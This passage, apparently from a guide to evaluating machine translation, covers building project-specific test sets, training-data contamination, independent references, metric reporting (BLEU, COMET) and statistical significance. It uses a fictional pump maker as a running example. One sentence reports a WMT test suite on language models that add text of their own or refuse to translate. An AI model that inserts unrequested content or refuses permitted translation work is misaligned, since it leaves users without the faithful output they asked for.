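These findings come from one reviewer per language and a small part of the set. The overall quality estimate also depends on the formula. FLORES+ has a stated quality standard of 90%, but its creators did not fully define the measure, so Taguchi and colleagues used two of their own. All four languages fell below 90% on one, but Asante Twi reached 94% on the other. The evidence of serious problems is much stronger for Jinghpaw than for Asante Twi.

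The researchers also showed that copying names from the source earned an average BLEU score of 0.29, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 100, which is too small to affect most comparisons. In a more informative experiment, they fine-tuned a small version of NLLB, Meta's multilingual translation model, on Jinghpaw stories, dictionary examples and filtered web data. For translation into English, its BLEU score on FLORES+ fell from 12.8 to 6.9, but its score on a separate set of everyday dialogues rose from 17.4 to 23.4.

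A developer would have discarded the new model based on FLORES+ but kept it based on the dialogues. Both decisions could be right, because the original model may be better for encyclopedia articles and the new one for conversation. However, the poor Jinghpaw references make the FLORES+ result harder to trust. Treating the dialogue set as representative of everything Jinghpaw speakers say would also be risky, because it had only 222 sentences.

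### When a general test is enough

A system's general translation quality often predicts its quality on specialised texts, because the same abilities help with most texts. A system that handles complicated sentences and produces good Polish has an advantage in both sport and medicine. Creating a new test set costs money, and a small or carelessly made one can be less reliable than a good public set.

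Tencent's results support this view. The company tested models on 5,000 samples of real-world material, split equally among ten subjects such as law, medicine and sport. Among models that answered without a separate reasoning step, the top model in every subject was one of the two overall leaders. Among those that used such a step, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first in all ten subjects. That model was also one of the two judges, which may have helped it, but such bias would not explain why the two leaders in the other group did so well.

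There were exceptions lower in the ranking. Gemma 4 31B scored more than five points below the smaller Gemma 4 26B in finance, but 2.5 points above it in sport. The ten categories also differed mainly in subject. Changing the language or format, or adding a glossary, may affect the order more than switching from politics to sport.

The WMT25 terminology results also show a positive but limited relationship between general similarity to the reference and use of the required terms. Across the systems in the sentence test, the two measures had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.39. If there are no ties, this means that they put about 70% of pairs of systems in the same order. The general similarity score is therefore useful for eliminating weak candidates, but it would often give the wrong answer when choosing between two good ones.

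A public test may therefore be enough for a first shortlist, as long as the list is not too short. In the Cohere table, the winners for glossary terms, long documents and structured files are all in the top five on general texts, but none is in the top three. A buyer should also keep any specialised system that supports an unusual language or format, even if its general score is low, as the iFlytek example shows.

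### Matching the test to the decision

A test set for deciding which system to buy should match the intended use more closely than one for shortlisting, and it should count the errors that would cause trouble in practice. Video games, for instance, contain placeholders that the software replaces with a player's name or a number, and a damaged placeholder can break the game. Tencent and the makers of the game *Honor of Kings* therefore counted placeholder errors separately. Human raters gave Tencent's model a total score of 89.6 and Gemma 4 26B 83.2. The models differed more sharply in how often they produced text in the wrong language. Gemma did so in 2.11% of samples, about nine times as often as Tencent's model. Tencent had trained its model on data from the same game team, so another studio would need to repeat the comparison on its own games.

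An update can make some translations worse without lowering the average score much. Tencent's new model scored 7.68 points higher than its predecessor on the real-world test, but did worse on 15.5% of the samples. One step in training Cohere's model improved accuracy but damaged a few less widely used languages, while the average barely changed, from 80.1 to 80.0. The team added another training step to repair the damage. Developers can find such losses by running both versions on the same texts and comparing the results separately for each language and type of text.

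A researcher usually wants to know whether a method works beyond one customer's documents, and results from a single domain are weak evidence of that. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports a combination of two training techniques that improved translation outside the training domain but not within it. A researcher who tested only within the training domain could have called the combination a failure.

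Some hypotheses also need a control condition. To find out whether correct terminology improves translation, Semenov and colleagues tested each system without a glossary, with a proper glossary, and with random words paired with their translations from the reference. The proper glossary raised o3-term-guide's chrF score by 7.4 points, but the random words raised it by 4.5. Much of the apparent benefit of terminology may therefore have come from giving the system part of the reference.

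| Decision | Suitable test set | What to examine | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting systems | A recent public set in the right languages, preferably with human ratings | Which systems are clearly too weak | The order of the stronger systems on the buyer's own texts |
| Buying a system | A project-specific set with the expected mix of texts, plus any glossary and instructions the system will have in use | The weighted average and the most harmful errors | Performance if the mix of texts changes |
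| Releasing an update | The project-specific set from the previous release, plus texts on which users have found errors | Losses in each language and type of text | Errors on material that the set does not cover |
| Testing a research hypothesis | Several public sets from different domains, or a special set that varies only the factor under study | Whether the effect recurs across domains and exceeds that of a control | Whether a particular user would benefit |

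## Building a project-specific test set

Suppose a maker of industrial pumps translates about 5 million words a year from English into German, in manuals, support chats and contracts. It wants to know whether to keep its current translation system or switch to another. No public test set contains these kinds of text in the same proportions, so the company has to build its own. The company is fictional, but most of the mistakes described below come from real projects.

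### Stating the decision and listing the texts

The company should first write down what it has to decide, naming the systems, the language direction and how the translations will be used. At the pump maker, translators correct the manuals and contracts, but the chats go straight to customers. The company should also decide whether it could use one system for chats and another for contracts. A team that skips this step is likely to collect whatever texts are easiest to export, and then find that each department interprets the results differently.

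The next step is to list the content types and their yearly volumes. In *Sampling for machine translation evaluation*, de la Fuente (2014) described how PayPal did this. An internal tool recorded the word count of every project and how much translators had changed the machine's output. These records showed which texts were common and which were hard. Other companies might start from a translation memory, a database of past source segments and their translations. At the pump maker, this would miss the chats entirely because no translator ever works on them.

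### Drawing documents at random

The company then draws documents at random within each content type.

| Content type | Words per year | Share of volume | Random sample | Words scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals | 3,000,000 | 60% | 24 manuals, one 500-word passage each | 12,000 |
| Support chats | 1,500,000 | 30% | 40 chats of about 150 words | 6,000 |
| Contracts | 500,000 | 10% | 12 contracts, one 500-word passage each | 6,000 |

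The manuals average 20,000 words, which is too long to score in full. The systems translate each selected manual whole, so that they have the context they would have in normal use, and annotators score one continuous passage chosen at random. Every selected manual contributes the same number of words, so a 40,000-word manual should have twice the chance of selection of a 20,000-word one. Otherwise, text from short manuals would be overrepresented. The same applies to contracts. Annotators can score the chats whole, so each chat has an equal chance of selection.

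Contracts make up a tenth of the volume but a quarter of the sample, because 2,400 words of legal text would be too few to draw many conclusions from. The company will have to correct for this overrepresentation when it averages the scores. The total amount of text it needs depends on how small a difference it wants to detect.

A random sample will include many easy texts, so it can seem wasteful. De la Fuente considered random sampling less informative than choosing texts based on knowledge of the content. PayPal used only strings of up to 20 words with no more than two formatting tags. When ranking systems, it also dropped segments that every system had translated similarly. These rules save annotators' time but change what the test measures, since a test without heavily tagged strings cannot show which system damages them.

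Dropping segments that the systems translate similarly also exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose two systems produce the same translation for 60% of segments and differ by an average of 10 points on the rest. The true gap is 4 points, but the filtered test would show 10. This is harmless if the company only wants to know which system is better, but not if it has to decide whether the improvement is worth the price.

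Hand-picking test sentences can bias the test against the current system, because employees who are asked for good examples will probably remember the ones it got wrong. Suppose the current system and a challenger each mistranslate 10% of sentences, and their errors are unrelated. On a set of the current system's known errors, that system gets nothing right and the challenger gets about 90% right, although the two are equally good. If the current system does far worse on the test than on a random sample of its everyday work, the test set may have this bias.

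### Rare text that can do a lot of damage

Some short passages matter more than their length suggests. Sim's *Using Test Sets to Evaluate Machine Translation* gives an example from Booking.com, where translating "Parking is available" as "There is free parking" would be a costly error. At the pump maker, the equivalents are safety warnings and liability clauses. If these make up 1% of the text and average 30 words each, a random sample of 24,000 words will contain only about eight of them.

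The company therefore draws 100 different warnings and liability clauses from across its manuals and contracts, and annotators record whether each translation contains a serious error. It keeps this result separate because adding these 3,000 words to the main sample would give 11% of the weight to text that makes up 1% of the company's total. Even then, good translations of chats could outweigh a dangerous mistake in the combined score.

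### Keeping test documents out of the training data

If the company or a supplier customises a system on past translations, the test documents must not be among them. A common shortcut is to shuffle all the sentences and set some aside, but *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) warns that this can put very similar sentences in both the training and test sets. Translation memories contain many repeats, and Intento, which sells machine translation services, says that duplicates can account for 60–80% of the data. If a sentence occurs five times and a random 10% of entries go into the test set, any copy in the test set has a 99.99% chance of having an identical copy in the training data.

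Researchers have made this mistake too. In *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) checked the German–English collection that Koehn and Knowles had used to compare domains. About 51% of the test sentences for software, 32% for laws and 29% for medicine also appeared in the training data. In a later split of the collection, from *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, the figure for the Koran was 97%.

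Aharoni and Goldberg made a new split without overlap, in which each sentence had only one translation. This cut the Koran collection from 533,128 sentence pairs to 17,982. A system trained on the new medical data still scored 56.5 BLEU on medical texts and only 18.3 on laws, so overlap alone did not explain the large losses between domains. For the pump maker, though, overlap could decide which system scores higher. If the current system has learned from the translation memory and the challenger has not, repeated sentences will make the current system look better than it would on new documents.

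Toutou, Harb and Basta (2026), in *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation*, show how large the effect can be. Earlier researchers had reported 61.5 BLEU for translating Egyptian hieroglyphs into German, but their released model scored 37.0 when the team tested it. Of the 50 reference translations, 16 also occurred in the training data. Five models scored between 60 and 84 on those 16 sentences, but between 31 and 39 on the other 34. One model led another by 5.9 points on the repeated sentences and trailed it by 1.9 on the new ones, though neither gap is reliable with so few sentences.

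Every document in that test also had sentences in the training data. Splitting by document would not have removed all the repetition, because half of the repeated translations also occurred in other documents. The instruction *Werde gekocht* ("be cooked"), for example, appeared 87 times in the training data. When Toutou and colleagues removed every sentence of the test documents from the training data and trained one model further, its score on the repeated sentences fell only from 77.9 to 73.3. The drop may also have been small because the model had already learned from the removed sentences before this extra training.

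The pump maker should therefore split by document and then search for remaining overlap, including near matches. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), on a language of northeast India, describes a test set of randomly chosen sentences and a check for identical English sentences in the training data. That check would miss a training sentence that differed from a test sentence only in a number. *Towards English* (2026), on legal translation into Mizo, describes a stricter rule that removes training sentences sharing more than 90% of their words with a test sentence. By a simple word count, a ten-word training sentence that differs from a test sentence by one word shares exactly 90%, so it would be kept.

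A more sensitive method measures the share of each test document's five-word sequences that also occur in the training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes this check on a collection of old Polish texts that had already been deduplicated and split by document. Of 2,944 test documents, 51 still had at least 90% of their sequences in the training data. Some were newspaper issues filed twice under neighbouring catalogue numbers, and others came from a book that two libraries had scanned. The researchers moved every document with at least 50% overlap to the training data and repeated the check until they found no more.

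The pump maker faces a similar problem, because a new pump's manual may repeat most of its predecessor's. Dropping every such manual would leave only unusually original ones in the test set. The company could instead keep all versions of a manual together in either the training set or the test set, or test only on documents written after the training data ends. The second option is closer to real use, where a customised system benefits from having learned earlier manuals. The company can then report separate scores for repeated and new passages. If its translation memory fills in exact repeats before the text reaches the system, the company should leave those repeats out of the score.

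### Writing the brief

Translators and annotators share the pump maker's brief, which might specify formal German for contracts, metric units, the company's own terms for parts, and whether to reproduce customers' typing errors in chats.

Past translations are readily available as references, but they may follow an older brief. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Amazon. The company's Hindi style guide now calls for everyday language, including some English words written in Hindi script. The existing references, which translators had produced by correcting an older system's output, used more formal words.

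The team trained one version of a language model to imitate the old translations, and a second to learn from the translators' corrections without imitating the results. The first scored 45.8 BLEU against the old references and the second 36.4. An LLM judge checked each segment for seven kinds of problem. Compared with the original model, the share of segments that passed every check rose by only 1.8 percentage points for the first version, but by 14.9 points for the second. Professional translators found a similar gain for the second version, 13.8 points, mostly from better style and fluency. They also found slightly more accuracy problems, so its low BLEU score may have been partly justified.

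If people who know the current brief rate a system highly but it scores poorly against the references, the references may not fit the brief. The pump maker can avoid this problem by commissioning new translations, or at least by having someone check the old ones against the brief.

### Commissioning independent references

References should also be independent of every system in the comparison. In 2020, WMT told translators not to post-edit machine output, but one agency post-edited it anyway for English–Czech. Kloudová, Bojar and Popel became suspicious when ONLINE-B, an anonymised online system, got the highest BLEU score even though annotators had placed it well below the best system (*Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, 2021).

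| System | Human score | BLEU with the official reference | BLEU with an independent reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUNI-DocTransformer | 82.8 | 35.9 | 36.5 |
| ONLINE-B | 70.5 | 41.1 | 31.1 |

The official reference was closer to ONLINE-B than to the better system in 104 of 130 documents. It also contained some of ONLINE-B's mistakes, such as "Endeavour" for "Endeavor" in a company's name. The agency eventually acknowledged what it had done. The official ranking was unaffected because annotators had compared the translations with the source, but anyone who later used the reference to compute BLEU would have ranked the two systems in the wrong order.

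The pump maker could easily repeat this mistake, since its translators probably see the current system's suggestions whenever they open a document. It should have them write the references without machine translation, then check whether the references are suspiciously close to one of the candidates.

References made independently of machine output cost more. Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human-Only*, assumed that post-editing costs about 60% as much as translating from scratch. At 12 cents a word, the pump maker's 27,000 words would cost €3,240 from scratch and €1,944 with post-editing. Post-edited references might also be better. In an English–German test, annotators gave 3.79 penalty points per segment to a new human translation and 2.98 to the best system's output after human correction.

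The human translation revised by a language model received the lowest penalty, 2.76. The pump maker could produce its references this way, using a model unrelated to either candidate. However, the model changed more of the human translation than the human editors changed of the machine translation, so such references may partly reflect the model's style.

Professional translations also vary in quality. In Chinese–English, Liu and colleagues found 5.63 penalty points per segment in WMT's original reference and 2.05 in a new one. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) compares four human translations of the same texts as references, and the worst translation made automatic metrics least reliable. The most useful reference was a standard professional translation. Translation scholars had carefully written new references, but they often restructured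 sentences, which makes a reference harder to compare with a system's output. A second translator should therefore check the pump maker's references for errors, without trying to make them more elegant.

Even good, independent references can produce misleading scores. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) reports that BLEU ranked three systems in the wrong order with every ordinary human reference, because output that read like a translation scored higher against those references. The pump maker therefore has annotators compare the translations with the source for its final choice, and keeps the references for automatic checks of later updates.

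### Setting aside a tuning set

Customising a system or writing a prompt takes trial and error, which needs texts separate from the test set. If staff tried 20 prompts on the test set and kept the best one, part of that prompt's lead would be luck, and its score would probably fall on new documents. The pump maker therefore draws another 12 manuals, 20 chats and 6 contracts and takes passages from them in the same way, which gives it a tuning set of 12,000 words.

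Microsoft advises users of its Custom Translator to choose tuning data that represents the documents they will translate, and to keep the tuning and test sets constant while they experiment with training data. *Custom MT engines*, a customer guide from the language technology company Tilde, calls for 500 to 2,000 sentence pairs in each set, ideally from a few representative documents. A few documents are easier to prepare, but they may all reflect one writer's habits.

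### Freezing the test set

Before the final comparison, the company freezes the test set. It saves the list of documents, the brief, the references and the random seed, a number that lets others repeat the draw. It also gives the set a version number and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. If someone later finds a mistake in a reference, the company corrects it in a new version and rescores both systems.

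Software can change a test set without anyone intending it. Google Cloud's custom translation service can automatically divide a customer's data into training, validation and test sets, and it re-balances the data after every import or deletion, according to the company's *Prepare training data*. A customer who added new manuals might then see a different score partly because the test had changed. Specifying the test set by hand should prevent this.

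A frozen test set can still leak. To test a system, the company has to send it the source texts, and some services' terms allow the provider to keep these texts and train on them. The references can stay in-house unless the company uses an LLM judge that needs them, because the judge's provider then receives them too.

A later version of the service may do better on the old test than on new documents. The company should therefore read the terms before it uploads anything, and keep in reserve a few sampled documents that no service has received. Its current supplier may already hold years of its manuals, which is another reason to test on recent ones.

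### Fixing the scoring plan before seeing the results

The company also decides in advance how it will turn the scores into a decision. At the pump maker, two annotators score each passage from 0 to 100 using ESA, without knowing which system produced it. The company weights the results by yearly volume. It will reject any system that makes serious errors in more than two of the 100 warnings and liability clauses, and choose the one with the higher average if both pass. Suppose these are the results:

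| | Current system | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals | 84 | 83 |
| Support chats | 86 | 80 |
| Contracts | 70 | 80 |
| Average weighted by yearly volume | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| Average weighted by words in the sample | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| Serious errors in 100 critical passages | 6 | 1 |

Without a plan, supporters of the current system could cite the average by volume, and supporters of the challenger could cite the average by words in the sample. The second average is misleading because the company deliberately included extra contracts in the sample. Under the plan, the current system fails on the critical passages, so the challenger wins despite its lower average by volume. If the company had decided at the start that it could use two systems, it might keep the current one for chats, where it does better.

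Pre-registration means recording such a plan before seeing the results. The WMT26 programme on Machine Translate lists a pre-registered audit of how translation metrics treat omissions and additions.

### Test suites for particular problems

A random sample shows how well a system handles typical texts, but it may contain a particular construction only once or twice. Test suites can fill this gap. WMT (2026) recommends them for finding serious flaws that good average scores can hide. That year's suites include one on language models that add text of their own or refuse to translate.

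*Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya et al., 2025) describes a suite of 465 items covering 55 phenomena, from idioms to verb tenses. One item is "The skiers skied the trail clean of snow", which is hard to translate into Russian without restructuring the sentence. A program compares each translation with lists and patterns of acceptable and unacceptable answers. At the start of the 2025 evaluation, these rules left about 45% of the translations undecided, so three annotators divided those among themselves. No two annotators independently judged the same translation, so how often they would have agreed is unknown.

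The team compared ten leading systems from WMT25. In the table, systems with the same rank are tied.

| System | Items passed | Rank in the suite | Official human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenyiil | 93.1% | 1 | 3 |
| Algharb | 93.1% | 1 | 5 |
| Yandex | 93.1% | 1 | 8 |
| Gemini | 91.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 89.7% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 4 | 89.5% | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.2% | 5 | 6 |
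| CommandA | 86.5% | 9 | 6 |
| UvA-MT | 83.7% | 10 | 10 |

Gemini was in the top group on both tests, and UvA-MT was last on both. But Yandex rose from eighth to joint first, and Shy-hunyuan-MT fell from second to joint fifth. Manakhimova and colleagues suggest that the suite measures how precisely systems handle hard details, while the official ranking also reflects fluency, style and coherence across a document. The official annotators may also have missed some errors, as Popov and colleagues found for the same language pair a year earlier.

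The gaps between systems are small. Yandex passed only 16 more items than Shy-hunyuan-MT, so a different choice of items might have changed the order. The ranking also depends on how the scores are averaged. Shy-hunyuan-MT is slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 when every item counts equally, but a point behind when each of the 13 categories counts equally. Some categories have very few items. UvA-MT scored 42.9% on verb semantics by passing three of seven items.

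A suite is therefore better for finding a system's weaknesses than for choosing an overall winner. The pump maker could write 60 items on the problems it fears most, such as part numbers, units and instructions like "Do not open the valve unless the pump is off". It should report these results by type of problem and leave them out of the average, because the number of items of each type doesn't reflect how often that problem occurs.

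The company could also submit its suite to WMT, which would send back translations from the participating systems for the company to evaluate. But WMT publishes all submitted source texts, so this would suit invented sentences better than passages from real contracts.

### Weighing a vendor's unpublished test set

Translation vendors also build private test sets and often advertise the results. They can have good reasons not to publish the texts, which may belong to customers and could end up in competitors' training data. But outsiders have much less basis for trusting the results, because the vendor chose the texts, the competitors' settings and the scoring method, and could have run several tests and published only the best result.

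| What the vendor should disclose | What outsiders can then judge |
|---|---|
| The source and dates of the texts, and how it chose them | Whether the texts resemble their own, and whether the vendor hand-picked them |
| Whether it trained or tuned its system on similar material, and how it checked for overlap | Whether its system had a head start |
| Who wrote the references, and whether they started from machine output | Whether the references favour one system |
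| The version, date, prompt and glossary for every system | Whether competitors had a fair chance |
| The scoring method, the number of segments and all the scores | How large the difference is, and whether chance or a biased judge could explain it |
| A random sample of texts with every system's translation | Whether the scores look right to someone who knows both languages |

Dhaipule and colleagues meet some of these conditions. They report that each of their two test sets has 5,000 segments from a different period than the training data, name the LLM judge, and had professional translators check part of the Hindi results. But company policy kept them from publishing the pass rates, so they report only the changes in those rates. A rise of 14.9 points could be from 20% to 34.9%, which would leave most segments with at least one problem, or from 80% to 94.9%, which would remove about three-quarters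 of the failures. The result is fairly good evidence that their method improved the model, but a customer cannot tell from it whether the translations are good enough to publish.

Some disclosures make a result less impressive but more useful. Tencent and Cohere, for instance, both disclosed links between some of their test material and their training data, so readers can discount those scores. Even a well-documented private result is mainly a reason to shortlist a system, which the pump maker can then run on its own frozen test set.

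## Comparing two systems on the same test set

When two systems translate the same texts, one usually scores higher. That system may be better, but the scoring software may have treated the two outputs differently, or the texts may happen to suit that system. Even a real difference may be too small for readers to notice.

### Making the scores comparable

Overlap metrics such as BLEU count shared words, so scores depend on how the software splits text into words, a step called tokenisation. With "don't" counted as one word, the wrong translation in the earlier example ("We don't speak Spanish.") scored 0.63 against the reference "We don't speak Italian.", and the correct one ("We do not speak Italian.") scored 0.52. Some tokenisers split "don't" into "do" and "n't". Both translations then share five of six words and three of five word pairs with the reference, so both score √(5/6 × 3/5),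 or about 0.71.

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured the effect using the same German–English translations each time, taken from the output of a WMT 2017 system.

| Scoring setup | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Tokeniser from Moses, a widely used toolkit | 31.2 |
| The same tokeniser, with compounds such as "rich-text" split | 31.7 |
| WMT's own tokeniser | 33.0 |
| WMT's own tokeniser, ignoring capital letters | 34.2 |

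The choice of tokeniser changed the score by about one point on average across 12 language directions, and Post notes that such differences are larger than many reported gains. The number of references matters even more, because a phrase can match any of them. One English–Finnish system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

The name of a test set can be ambiguous. WMT's 2014 English–German set exists in two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, and many researchers did not specify which they had used. Post also tried to work out which BLEU settings seven influential papers had used, but could not tell for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer.

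Post's solution was sacreBLEU, a program that downloads the references itself, applies WMT's tokenisation and prints a signature. The signature is a short string of codes that records the settings. In Post's example, `c.mixed` means capital letters count, `l.en-de` means the direction is English to German, and `#.1` means there is one reference. The other codes give the smoothing method (a way of handling zero counts), the test set, the tokeniser and the software version. Two BLEU scores with the same signature are comparable. If the signatures differ, or a paper gives none, it is safest to obtain both systems' translations and score them with the same command.

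### Copied scores and missing tests

Researchers often skipped these precautions. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. Each paper compared the translation quality of at least two systems.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Reported BLEU | 98.8% |
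| Used BLEU alone, with no other metric or human evaluation | 74.3%, rising to 82.1% in 2019–2020 |
| Compared new scores with scores copied from earlier papers | Nearly 40% in 2019–2020 |
| Compared systems that had used different data | 38.5% in 2019–2020 |

Statistical significance tests, which check whether chance could explain a difference, also became less common. The share of papers using them peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4%) relied on BLEU alone, copied scores without using sacreBLEU, ran no significance test and compared systems that had used different data.

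Comparing copied BLEU scores is risky. In WMT's 2020 Japanese–English task, NiuTrans scored 26.6 BLEU and Tohoku-AIP-NTT 25.5, although human raters placed the Tohoku system first. When Marie and colleagues changed the tokenisation and punctuation in the Tohoku output and the reference, its score rose to 27.8. A researcher who compared that copied figure with NiuTrans's 26.6 would have picked the system the raters preferred, but only because the two scores were computed on differently processed text.

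Scores with the same signature can still differ because the systems were trained on different data. Marie and colleagues trained the same kind of English–German system twice, once without sentences longer than 120 units (words or parts of words) and once without those longer than 60. The first scored 30.9 BLEU and the second 26.6. Such filters are so routine that researchers rarely describe them, and a new method can seem to beat an old one only because its training data included longer sentences.

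These figures cover only what the papers reported up to 2020. BLEU has since lost its central place. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that no single metric dominated by 2024. But the newer metrics have similar reporting problems.

### Trained metrics have versions too

In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored one system's translations with the same COMET-22 model under different versions of the COMET software. Anyone who installs COMET under an old version of Python gets an outdated version, with no obvious sign that something is wrong.

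| Direction | Outdated COMET software | Current software in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.796 | 0.837 |
| English–Chinese | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| German–English | 0.851 | 0.855 |
| Chinese–English | 0.795 | 0.803 |

The error lowers the English–German score and raises the English–Chinese one, so adding a constant to both would not correct it. Running the model with less precise numbers to save time can also distort the scores. Going from 32 to 16 bits made no meaningful difference, but with 8-bit numbers the English–German score rose from 0.822 to 0.852, and the share of system pairs on which the metric agreed with people about which was better fell from 88.5% to 38.5%.

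COMET can also miss failures that an overlap metric would detect. In an English–Russian test, correct Russian translations scored 0.853, Ukrainian translations of the same texts scored 0.797, and a file of empty lines scored 0.316. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score of any empty or wrong-language translation to zero before averaging. They also released sacreCOMET, which prints a signature for COMET scores, because some papers do not make clear which COMET model they used.

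LLM judges are harder to keep constant because a provider can change or withdraw the model. Kocmi and colleagues left such judges out of their study because outsiders cannot replicate scores from a model that is not public. A team that uses one should save the exact model name, the date, the prompt and the judge's raw answers, and score both systems in the same session.

### Separating a difference from chance

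A test set is a sample, and a different sample would have given different scores. Paired bootstrap resampling estimates how much the result depends on the particular texts in the test. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, described the procedure for translation:

1. Run both systems on the same n segments.
2. Draw n segments at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some segments will appear several times and others not at all.
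3. Score both systems on this new set and record which one wins.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
5. If one system wins at least 95% of the time, conclude that it is better at the 95% level.

Suppose a test has only five segments, A to E, and the new system's score minus the old system's is +12, −6, +5, −3 and +7. The average is +3. Three redraws might look like this:

| Segments drawn | Differences | Average |
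|---|---|---|
| A, C, C, D, E | +12, +5, +5, −3, +7 | +5.2 |
| A, B, B, D, E | +12, −6, −6, −3, +7 | +0.8 |
| B, B, C, D, D | −6, −6, +5, −3, −3 | −2.6 |

The new system wins two of the three. A real test needs far more than five segments to represent the variety of texts a system will translate.

The method suits BLEU because a BLEU score is not an average of segment scores, so the usual formulas for averages do not apply. It also works for metrics that are averages. Dropping the 25 lowest and 25 highest of the 1,000 differences leaves a range that is an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap. This interval is often more useful than just calling the gap "significant", because it shows how large or small the gap could plausibly be.

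Koehn checked the method on 30,000 sentences from the European Parliament. For convenience, the systems he compared used the same software, trained to translate into English from different languages. He split the sentences into smaller test sets and counted how often the bootstrap correctly identified the better system, treating the result on the full set as the truth.

| True difference | 100 sentences | 300 sentences | 600 sentences | 3,000 sentences |
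|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 BLEU | 7% | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| 2.0 BLEU | 31% | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| 4.3 BLEU | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the significance test failed to identify the better system, it was nearly always inconclusive and rarely chose the wrong one. A "not significant" result therefore doesn't show that two systems are equal. When the true difference was half a point, the test usually missed it even with 3,000 sentences.

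A large difference in BLEU can also be statistically insignificant. Marie and colleagues took the Tohoku system's output and replaced one sentence with a single token repeated 10,000 times. The BLEU score fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the bootstrap found no significant difference. About 37% of the bootstrap's redraws leave out the damaged sentence, and in those the two versions tie. The original can therefore score higher in only about 63% of redraws, short of the 95% needed for significance.

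Approximate randomisation, a common alternative to bootstrap resampling, randomly swaps the two systems' outputs on each segment and checks how often the resulting score gap is as large as the real one. *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a blog post, notes that the two methods seem to lead to the same conclusions in machine translation, and that sacreBLEU has offered both since version 2.0.

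Neither test accounts for every source of random variation in scores. Training the same system again from a different random starting point can change its score, so a researcher who claims that a method works should train several versions with it and several without it. A company choosing between two finished products can ignore this variation, because it will use the same product it tested.

### How many segments a comparison needs

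It is better to work out the size of a test before paying annotators than to discover afterwards that it was too small. For a score that is an average over segments, such as ESA, the approximate number needed is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences, which measures how much the gap between the two systems varies from segment to segment. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists.

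With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 7.84 × (20 / 2)² = 784 segments. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the number of segments needed, to 3,136. A test set of 200 segments can detect a difference of about 4 points.

The standard deviation of 20 is an assumption, and a team can replace it with an estimate from a pilot of perhaps 50 segments. If the estimate is 15, 441 segments are enough to detect a 2-point difference, and if it is 30, the team needs 1,764.

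Comparisons between leading systems often use too few segments to detect small differences reliably. In Zouhar and colleagues' English–Japanese trial of contrastive error span annotation (ESA), annotators scored the same 97 segments under several conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.3 points higher than Algharb when translations appeared one at a time, 0.8 lower when they appeared in pairs, and 0.6 higher when they appeared in threes. If the per-segment score differences between the systems had a standard deviation of 20, a test of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 5.7 points, so these reversals are not surprising.

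The formula also assumes that both systems translate the same texts. If they translated different texts, differences in difficulty would add to the noise. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) estimated this effect on past WMT data in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* For English–German in 2022, using separate texts raised the variance by 128%, so a team would have needed about 2.3 times as many human scores for the same precision. For English–Chinese in 2023, the variance rose by only 16%.

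### What this means for the pump maker

The pump maker's test had 24 passages from manuals, 40 chats and 12 passages from contracts. Weighted by yearly volume, the current system led by 1.4 points. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 20 within each type of text, the margin of error at the 95% level is:

1.96 × 20 × √(0.6²/24 + 0.3²/40 + 0.1²/12) = about 5.3 points

The true difference could therefore range from 6.7 points in favour of the current system to 3.9 points in favour of the challenger. The company's passages are fairly long, which may make their scores less variable. But even with a standard deviation of 10, the margin of error would be 2.6 points, and the lead could still be due to chance. Most of the uncertainty comes from the manuals, which account for 60% of the weight but only 24 passages, so adding more manual passages would reduce it most.

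The company planned to choose the system with the higher average if both passed the check on critical passages. It should have added a rule for results this close, such as choosing the cheaper system.

The check is more informative, but it also has a margin of error. The current system made serious errors in six of 100 critical passages, which is consistent with a true rate between about 2.2% and 12.6%. This is fairly good evidence that the system exceeds the company's 2% limit. The challenger made one such error, which is consistent with any rate up to about 5.4%. It passed under the company's rule, but the company would need to test several hundred critical passages to be confident that the challenger's true rate is below 2%.

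### Segments from the same document

Ten segments from one manual provide less information than ten segments from ten manuals. Segments from the same manual share a subject, a writer and a vocabulary, so a system that handles one well will probably handle the others well too. In Koehn's data, blocks of 300 consecutive sentences had BLEU scores from 21 to 37. When he spread each sample of 300 across the whole collection, the scores ranged only from 27 to 31.

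A standard correction multiplies the number of segments by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

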